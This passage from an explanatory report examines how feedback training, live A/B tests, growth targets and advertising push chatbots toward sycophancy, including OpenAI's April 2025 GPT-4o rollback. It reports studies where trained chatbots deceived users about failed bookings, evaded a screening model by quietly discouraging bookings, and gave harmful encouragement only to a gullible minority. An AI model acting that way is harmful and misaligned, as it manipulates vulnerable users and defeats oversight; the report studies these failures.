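| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant first experience, which raised later ratings | Leave out the harms, so that more users took the step |
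| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well in most of these situations, although it was already rather agreeable about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Early tests with a different training method gave similar results, so the problem doesn't seem specific to KTO.

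Many real people would rate a therapist higher for telling them a hard truth, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mix of users. As few as 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and to behave properly with everyone else. This earned the most reward, because giving everyone harmful encouragement would have lost the approval of the other 98%.

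The chatbot could tell susceptible users from others because the background descriptions hinted that the susceptible ones were gullible or over-dependent on it. The result also held without these hints, which could have made the task artificially easy. Some detail that distinguished the users who would reward the chatbot was apparently enough.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total.

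The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Screening often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder for a screening model or the user to notice. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

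In the therapy and political settings, the screening model removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully. It trained only on borderline cases that passed the screen, yet its behaviour became more harmful than those cases.

Standard tests missed much of the damage. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. The added safety data improved some scores but did not fix the behaviour in therapy-style conversations, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought it had solved the problem.

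The researchers also let one of the chatbots write out its reasoning before answering. With susceptible users, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, so these justifications are weak evidence of any deliberate strategy. But they suggest that a developer can't rely on a model's reasoning to correct behaviour that training has rewarded.

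### From simulated users to real ones

The experiment shows what training does when some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do so, because the researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would like. They describe their setting for risky advice as unrealistic. The booking result depends least on the simulation, since real customers also can't see that a booking has failed until they reach the airport.

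Simulated users can also be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. A developer using them could therefore overestimate how readily customers would approve of a poor answer.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o could simulate particular people by running the same experiment with real participants and with simulations built from their profiles. Overall, the simulations ranked four chatbots in roughly the same order as the participants did. But when the simulations held their own conversations, they picked the person's favourite chatbot only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite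 69% of the time. Simulated users are therefore better evidence about broad tendencies than about individuals. This matters for the finding that a chatbot can target a susceptible 2% of users, which depends on differences between individuals.

*PRISM-X* also provides evidence from real feedback. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. The researchers used those ratings to train two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one on everyone's ratings together and one with an adjustment for each person. Two years later, 530 of the same people chatted with both versions, the original model, and a model given instructions based on their profile, without knowing which was which.

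People preferred the trained models, but those models had also become more sycophantic. An automated judge scored them 0.50 points higher on a ten-point scale for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for acting like a friend. Both traits were associated with higher ratings, even after the researchers controlled for answer length. Real ratings therefore moved the models in the direction the simulations suggested, but much less. One reason may be that the participants rated ordinary conversations, while Williams and colleagues had chosen situations where they expected problems.

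Kirk and colleagues compared the chatbot each person rated highest with the one they spoke to first or wrote to most. The two matched only 30% to 39% of the time. A developer that chose between these models by how much people typed would often have picked one users liked less.

### Sycophancy, trust and the wish to return

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether flattery makes people want to use a chatbot again. The researchers first measured how common flattery was in 11 models. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

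They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Both chatbots were versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

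After talking to the agreeable version, people rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers half a point higher and were 0.6 points more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. The effects on people's judgement were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

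Many participants didn't recognise the flattery. They often called the sycophantic chatbot objective or honest. Telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

The experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one, so they can't separate people's liking for flattery from their dislike of being told off. Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral version because people tended to take "neutral" replies as approval. The live chats also dealt with ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, which makes those results better evidence that the advice misled people. All three experiments measured people's stated intention to return rather than whether they actually returned.

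*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users had written about ChatGPT's flattery and found that some had stopped chatting with it and used it only for practical tasks. These users would have given a developer that tracked how much people chatted a reason to reduce sycophancy. A survey of intentions can't show how they and the users who keep chatting balance out in a real product.

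### What a month of use changes

A rating at the end of a single conversation can also miss effects that take weeks to appear. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very friendly. The researchers made them by adjusting the model's internal activity, which is harder for a user to override than a written instruction.

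In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. A developer choosing a model after one conversation would have overestimated the friendly versions' lasting appeal.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. People were sadder when conversations with the friendly versions ended, by about 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month, while their sense that the chatbot understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting something more while liking it less, as the two-selves model predicts. They found no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health after four weeks.

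Moderately friendly versions did best on both appeal and attachment. The study also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that friendliness had risen by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. That trend is consistent with developers selecting for whatever users like, though they could equally have made chatbots friendlier on purpose.

In 2025, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied heavier use of ChatGPT by surveying over 4,000 users and following 981 people in a month-long trial. The people who used the chatbot most tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more emotionally and to spend less time with other people.

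This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to chat beyond a daily minimum. Someone who was already lonely might have chatted more for that reason. A breakup halfway through the month could have made a person both lonelier and more likely to talk to a chatbot, and adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't remove that effect. Heavy use could also have made people lonelier, for instance by taking up their evenings. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to assign the amount of use at random.

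The correlation matters to developers even if heavy use does not cause loneliness. If the heaviest users are the loneliest, measuring a product by message count gives the most weight to people who are already struggling, and any training on their conversations draws heavily on what keeps them talking.

### How Claude's users rated risky conversations

The strongest evidence from actual use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two academic groups. It looked for conversations that could leave someone "disempowered", meaning that they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their own values. Examples include a chatbot confirming that a user's family is spying on them, declaring a partner abusive after hearing one side, or writing every message in a romance. The study mainly measured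 the potential for such harm, since the researchers couldn't see what people did afterwards.

Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that staff didn't have to read them. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. That rate is low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

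The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of harm. In reality distortion cases where users had visibly adopted or acted on a false belief, approval was also above average. These users apparently didn't know anything had gone wrong. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, and many of these users expressed regret. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then said things like "it wasn't me".

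Ratings seem to reflect harms only when users notice them during the conversation. This is a serious gap if a developer trains on those ratings, because users don't notice a successful deception.

However, the ratings don't prove that people preferred the risky answers. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. The classifier may also have confused "mild" with "moderate", the levels on either side of the researchers' cutoff. Its labels fell within one level of human judgement over 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

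Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models favoured disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select from increasingly large samples of them. The reward model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, barely changed the rate of disempowering ones, so it neither shared the bias in the thumbs data nor corrected for it.

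Disempowerment potential also rose over the year in the rated conversations, most sharply around June 2025. Training on feedback could be a cause, but people may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the kinds of people leaving ratings may have changed. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

### The case for listening to users

People are better judges than these results might suggest, especially when a developer asks them the right question. In the four-week trial, the friendly versions were more engaging, but people rated them no more helpful than the cold ones throughout. A developer that asked "was this helpful?" would have had little reason to make the chatbot friendlier. Ratings can also expose mistakes, as they did with the regretted messages to partners and relatives.

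Feedback from real people improved the *PRISM-X* models in ways unrelated to flattery. The trait most closely linked to high ratings was specificity, meaning concrete advice tailored to the person. Multiplying each trait's increase by its link with ratings gives a rough estimate of how much it contributed to the models' gains. Specificity accounts for about 2.2 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for acting like a friend. On that estimate, ignoring users' ratings to avoid flattery would have done more harm than good.

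Paid annotators aren't a neutral alternative to users, because they also like agreement and can miss the same hidden errors. Williams and colleagues cite a separate study in which training on annotators' judgements led models to mislead the annotators on factual and coding questions. One advantage of annotators is that the model usually has no information about them, so it can't adapt to one gullible person as it could with a user, though it can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

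There is also a moral objection to correcting people's preferences. In the model of two selves, the thoughtful self counts as the real one, but an outsider can't easily tell which self is choosing. The man who can't sleep might decide, on reflection, that an hour of company at one in the morning was worth being tired the next day. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to defer, and that deferring isn't always harmful, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. A company that overrides its users' choices replaces their judgement with its own, and it has commercial interests.

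How strong this objection is depends on what replaces the rating. It is paternalistic for a company to override the rating with its own idea of a good life, but much less so to check it against what the same person has said they want. What people say they want also appears to be stable. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants agreed that the description they had written two years earlier still matched how they wanted an AI to behave. They were also much more comfortable with personalisation based on what they chose to tell a chatbot than with personalisation inferred from their data or behaviour (74 against 53 on a 100-point scale). But people may describe the user they would like to be. Someone can sincerely ask for blunt advice and still press thumbs-down when they get it, and the request and the rating alone are not enough to decide which one the developer should train on.

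## How live tests and growth targets choose the released model

A developer that never trains on ratings can still end up with a flattering model if it tests several candidates on the public and releases the one that does best.

### Choosing between candidates

Suppose a developer has two candidates for its next release and plans to ship the one that brings people back more often. Compared with the current model, candidate A is two points more useful and no more flattering. Candidate B is one point more useful and three points more flattering. Let return visits $R$ rise by half the gain in usefulness $u$ plus half the gain in flattery $f$:

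$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}u + \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

Model A scores 1 and model B scores 2, so the developer releases B, even though it is less useful than A. This can happen even if nobody on the team wants flattery. The mistake is hard to spot afterwards because users never see A. They can only compare B with the model it replaced, and B is more useful than that model, so users who say the update helped them are right.

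With more candidates, the result depends on how much they differ from one another. Suppose usefulness and flattery vary independently across ten candidates, in bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_f$. The best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the highest $R$ is expected to raise usefulness and flattery by:

$$\Delta u = 1.54 \times \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_f^2}}, \qquad \Delta f = 1.54 \times \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_f^2}}$$

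If both standard deviations are 1, usefulness and flattery each rise by about 1.1 points. If the candidates vary three times as much in flattery, usefulness rises by only 0.5 points and flattery by 4.4. Return visits respond equally to usefulness and flattery in both cases, but the candidates in the second case differ mostly in flattery, so selection mostly raises flattery. If the more flattering candidates in that case also tended to be less useful (a correlation below about −0.33), the selected candidate would on average be less useful than a typical one.

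A developer can protect itself by screening candidates before the live test. A rule against increasing flattery by more than two points would have disqualified B. But a screen can only catch problems it measures. If the developer keeps only the candidates that do best at maths and coding, the finalists will be similarly good at both, so the result of the live test will depend mainly on qualities the screen didn't measure.

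The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* compares repeated live testing to evolution. If updates were random mutations and a developer kept only those that retained users well, the process would strictly be evolutionary optimisation. Real updates aren't random, because engineers design them. Engineers can refuse to build a version that flatters people, but they can also learn which changes win tests and build more of them, which would make the drift towards retention faster than evolution. The essay also cites OpenAI's purchase of Statsig, whose founders, according to the announcement, believed that the best products come from rapid experimentation.

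### The version called HH

In April 2025, OpenAI chose an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in much this way. The company published two accounts of what went wrong. A third, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), appeared in the New York Times and drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down, better use of memory, and fresher data. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal takes one point off a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points. With any one change, the answer still loses 0.6 points, so testing each change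 separately would not reveal the problem. With all three, it gains 0.2 points, and training begins to encourage flattery.

OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the update with slightly different recipes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company chose the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and gave them to some of its users in an A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from a version staff came to call HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Since all the tested versions had scored well on intelligence and safety, differences in personality may explain much of this preference.

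HH also went through what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated the user too lavishly.

The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process. The company therefore had to weigh favourable results from a live test against some employees' impressions, and it went with the live test.

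The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT called them geniuses. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), which OpenAI says removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

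### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second explanation, on 2 May, it named the thumbs signal and admitted releasing the update despite its testers' doubts.

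Neither account mentions that HH brought people back more often, although OpenAI says in the second that its live tests measure "usage patterns". If the four employees are right, HH did well on a measure that covers a longer period than a thumbs-up does. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would then prevent a repeat only if the company looked beyond whether users return in the next few days.

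The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both statements could be true if the discussion took place outside formal testing, but then the release process missed what some staff already suspected.

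Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects further explanations that OpenAI employees gave in public. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. The system message probably wasn't the whole cause, since OpenAI changed it on the Sunday and withdrew the model anyway.

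This evidence doesn't show how much of the damage came from training and how much from selection. The sycophancy scores of the losing finalists would help separate the two. If those versions flattered users nearly as much as HH did, the new training recipe caused most of the damage, and OpenAI would have had a similar problem whichever version it released. If they flattered users much less, the live test led OpenAI to choose the most sycophantic finalist.

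### Users' preferences before the April update

The version that OpenAI restored, called GG inside the company, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's claim that the restored version had "more balanced behavior" was therefore true only in comparison with HH.

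GG dates from late March, so it was almost certainly the update of 27 March 2025. OpenAI said the update made GPT-4o feel more intuitive and collaborative, write more concisely and use fewer emojis, according to a copy of its description in the forum post *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025). Nothing in that description would have warned users about flattery.

The problem may have started even earlier. In March, Altman and other company leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG wasn't released until the end of that month, so many of those people had probably been talking to an earlier version.

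A longer-running use of feedback could explain this. *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a February 2026 Wall Street Journal article syndicated in To Vima, reports that OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers to their own questions, then trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. The article cites unnamed people involved in the training, who don't say which updates used the data. But OpenAI described April's thumbs data as an additional signal, which is consistent with users' preferences already having shaped the model in another way.

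The same people said that OpenAI's staff credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. It is hard to know how much its personality contributed, because over the same period ChatGPT also gained a more humanlike voice and a better memory, and GPT-4o improved at technical work.

### Which promises can be checked

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when live tests looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, consider letting volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

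The promise about announcements is the easiest to check. By early 2026, OpenAI was publishing notes even when it changed only a model's tone. Its *Model Release Notes* for 22 January describe making GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast version of its model at the time, more conversational. On 10 February, OpenAI announced that it had changed the same model again to sound "more measured and grounded". But the January entry lists only improvements, so OpenAI kept the part of the promise about limitations less well.

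There is indirect evidence that testing improved. OpenAI sped up its work on sycophancy tests after April 2025. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test three years earlier. GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. These results don't show how OpenAI approved the release, but it probably couldn't have achieved them without changing something.

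In its August statement, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It did not say what the new measures were or how much they counted. Its promise to side with testers when they object to a version that won its live test is even harder to check, because the public would not normally learn that a version had been held back for that reason.

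### Daily users as a company goal

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the New York Times that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of its products. He said the decision was controversial because researchers who were used to judging a system by how impressive it was asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

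That August, OpenAI said publicly that its goal was not to hold people's attention. It added reminders to take a break during long sessions, which it would have had little reason to do if it cared only about time spent. In October, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that listed, among other goals, 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

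The August statement and the October goal can both be sincere. In a count of daily active users, someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who talks for five hours, so the goal rewards frequent use but doesn't directly reward long conversations. Suppose 100 people each use a chatbot three days a week on average, which makes about 43 daily users. To gain 5%, the company could attract five more people with the same habits, or get the original 100 to come back on one extra day every seven weeks or so.

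A target for daily users is also a poor way to notice rare harm. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version doubled that share, and everyone newly affected went from never opening the app to opening it every day, the share of people active on a given day would rise by 0.07 percentage points. In an A/B test with 100,000 people per version, roughly half of them active each day, chance alone would produce a bigger difference about three times in four. A larger test might detect the increase, but it would count as a success because daily use had risen.

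Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that OpenAI reduced engagement by making ChatGPT less sycophantic after the GPT-4o episode. The company then spent much of the second half of 2025 looking for ways to raise engagement without making ChatGPT sycophantic again, according to the column. The column gives no figures for the drop, and its author discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, but Turley's message about the safer model is consistent with this account.

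OpenAI's leaders have also linked a warmer personality to growth. The Information reported in early 2026 that ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users, short of the billion the company had hoped to reach by the end of 2025. Growth had slowed after the launch of GPT-5, which some users found colder than GPT-4o and less of an advance than they expected. OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth had picked up again thanks to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were warmer and better at workplace tasks. Because both changes arrived together, it's impossible to tell from the recovery which one brought people in. Still, a product team with a growth target could easily conclude that it shouldn't make the next model less warm.

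A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic. For example, it can be kind to a man who has slept badly and still tell him that his nightly whisky is part of the problem. A growth target doesn't reward that honesty, so the developer needs a separate test for sycophancy, even if it designs the chatbot's personality carefully.

### "Better use of user signals"

In December 2025, Altman raised the alert to a "code red" after Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. He told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Altman also called for "better use of user signals".

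Tangermann interprets this as a plan to increase engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy, which goes further than the quoted words. Corrections, repeated questions and complaints are user signals too, and a developer could use them to make a model more accurate. "Better" might even mean filtering out the kind of approval that had misled OpenAI in April. But OpenAI was trying to win users back at the time of the memo, and Altman reportedly also wanted its models to be more personable.

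Such priorities can affect safety. OpenAI withdrew its model router that month after the router had reportedly reduced daily use. According to The Decoder, the router had also been sending conversations with signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them, so free users lost that feature. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on safety benchmarks, which may make up for the loss. It also said feedback showed that free users preferred the standard chat experience.

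Others have since repeated the claim that OpenAI optimises for daily users, but not always with new evidence. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in an essay that DT Next published as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, but she attributed it to existing reports. She suggested flattery was the likely method without claiming to have seen it used. The strongest evidence is still Turley's account of what OpenAI measures, together with what employees told reporters about HH and the October memo. It shows that daily use affected which model OpenAI released and what its staff worked towards, but not that OpenAI put daily use directly into a model's reward.

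OpenAI's public statements in 2026 don't rule out the same goal. When it announced plans to test advertising in January, it pledged not to "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", though a columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2026) doubted it could keep that pledge. The pledge covers one measure of engagement but doesn't mention return visits. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports that the company's daily and weekly user numbers keep reaching record highs. It describes a cycle in which better models bring wider use, wider use brings revenue, and revenue pays for the computing power behind the next models.

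### Public leaderboards

Altman also wrote in his memo that OpenAI should be at the top of leaderboards such as LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. A high rank gives a developer publicity that its own A/B tests can't, because the leaderboard compares models from rival companies.

A leaderboard of this kind also rewards answers that people approve of. Voters judge an answer soon after reading it, so they have many of the same weaknesses as people pressing thumbs-up, and they have less reason to care whether the advice works. On the day OpenAI announced the March update to GPT-4o, Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, noted that it had just reached second place on LM Arena, behind Gemini 2.5. If that update was GG, the model that ranked second was one that Altman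 would soon call too sycophantic. The rank doesn't prove that flattery won the votes, since the update had also improved at coding and following instructions, but it gave OpenAI no warning of sycophancy.

Small preferences for style can matter a great deal when the leading models are close. Chess-style ratings, which many such leaderboards use, translate a 400-point lead into odds of ten to one. If two models give equally good answers but voters choose the friendlier one 55% of the time, friendliness is worth:

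$$400 \times \log_{10}\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 35 \text{ points}$$

A developer could gain those points by changing the tone and nothing else.

A developer could gain points by luck if a leaderboard let it test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and chance errors in the votes give each score a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will overstate that version's true quality by nearly 8 points on average. Publishing every result would solve this, but it wouldn't change what the voters reward.

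Short comparisons can also miss what people will like over months of use. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, someone built a website where users could compare the two without knowing which was which. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* reported that a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5. This is only a rough guide, because these people chose both to take the test and to share the outcome. Yet many users protested that same month, demanding GPT-4o back. Someone who has confided in a model for a year may miss it for reasons that a few anonymous answers can't show, such as its familiar manner.

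### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it planned to shut down GPT-4o. Within days of the protests, Altman announced that paying users could keep it and that the company would watch how many people used it to decide when to retire it. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI said it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February because use had dwindled. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still choosing it each day.

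That figure understates how many people would have used GPT-4o if they could. Most of the people in the calculation had no access to it, because it was available only to those paying at least $20 a month, and subscribers had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. The figure therefore depended partly on how hard the company had made the model to choose, though usage figures are often treated as a measure of what people want.

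Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that about 100,000 people were affected, assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. To Vima's article suggests the number could be hundreds of thousands. The higher estimate seems more likely, since the New York Times had already put ChatGPT's daily audience at hundreds of millions.

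According to people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials also gave a reason in internal meetings that the company did not emphasise in public, which was that it had found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer models. A group of lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users was by then in the courts, and the plaintiffs' lawyers credited those cases with forcing the decision. If the internal account is accurate, OpenAI put safety ahead of the wishes of some of its most devoted users. A company guided only by engagement would have been less likely to do that, although by then OpenAI was risking the loyalty of only a very small share of its customers.

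More than 20,000 people signed petitions against retiring GPT-4o. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. The Human Line Project, a support group, said most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. This evidence can't show whether the model did more good than harm, because people it helped had a reason to speak up and the support group hears from people who were hurt. GPT-4o was also the default model in the most widely used chatbot, so it would have appeared in many of the delusion cases even if it was no riskier than its rivals.

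The protests influenced later models. OpenAI said it had taken users' fondness for GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also let people choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot was. OpenAI's notes for GPT-5.3 Instant said the model directly reflected user feedback on problems that benchmarks often miss but that affect whether ChatGPT feels helpful or frustrating.

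Letting users set the warmth themselves means OpenAI no longer has to find one personality for everyone, so the version that does best on average in a live test has less influence. It also gives the choice to users, including those most attached to GPT-4o. Some of them were already trying to rebuild the model for themselves through OpenAI's API, where it remained available after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

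## How subscriptions, advertising and running costs shape the incentive

Every answer a chatbot gives costs its developer money, so extra use is worth encouraging only if it earns more than it costs. OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025 and used computing power that cost an estimated $9 billion or more, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That cost presumably includes training new models as well as running existing ones. Whether a developer gains from keeping people talking depends on who pays it and for what.

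### What each kind of payment rewards

Suppose a developer can release either a brief version of its chatbot or a chatty one. A typical user solves 20 problems a month with either version, but sends 300 messages to the brief one and 600 to the chatty one. Each message costs the developer 1 cent to answer. The table shows the developer's monthly profit per user under four ways of earning money. All the figures are invented.

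| Source of revenue | Brief version | Chatty version |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription at $20 a month | $17.00 | $14.00 |
| Advertising worth 1.5 cents per message on average | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Metered use at 3 cents per message | $6.00 | $12.00 |
| Business contract at 50 cents per solved problem | $7.00 | $4.00 |

Advertising and metered use favour the chatty version, while the subscription and the contract favour the brief one. But subscription income also depends on renewals. If 95% of subscribers renew each month, the average subscriber pays for 20 months, and the brief version earns $17 × 20 = $340. If the chatty version is pleasant enough to raise renewals to 96%, the average subscriber pays for 25 months, and it earns $14 × 25 = $350. One extra renewal per hundred subscribers each month is therefore enough to make doubling their use worthwhile. Flattery could cost even less, since it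 might raise renewals without lengthening conversations.

Metered pricing gives developers an incentive to make responses longer than necessary, but a customer with a large bill has good reason to check whether a rival can do the same work for less. The incentive also depends on the customer's own business. If a companion app buys metered access to a model and wants long conversations, both the app company and the model's developer gain from them.

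A free user who sees no ads brings in no revenue directly, so the developer has reason to limit their use or persuade them to subscribe. OpenAI, for example, says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that free users can refuse ads if they accept fewer free messages a day.

### Advertising in chatbots in December 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By late October, OpenAI had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 two months earlier, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. The ads appear below answers on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US, so some paying customers see them. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) compared the main chatbots on 6 December.

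| Product | Ads in the chat? | What can influence the ads |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on Free and Go | The current chat and rough location; past chats and memory if personalisation is on |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | The current chat; chat history and other Microsoft data if personalisation is on |
| Google's AI Mode in Search | Yes, in English in 12 countries | The search; the user's Google ad profile if personalisation is on |
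| Gemini app | No | Google doesn't use the chats for ads by default |
| Meta AI | No | The chats influence ads on Facebook and Instagram |
| Amazon's Alexa+ | Yes | The user's Amazon activity |
| Grok | Promised to advertisers in August 2025, with no sign of a launch | – |
| Perplexity | No, after phasing them out in late 2025 | – |
| Claude | No | – |

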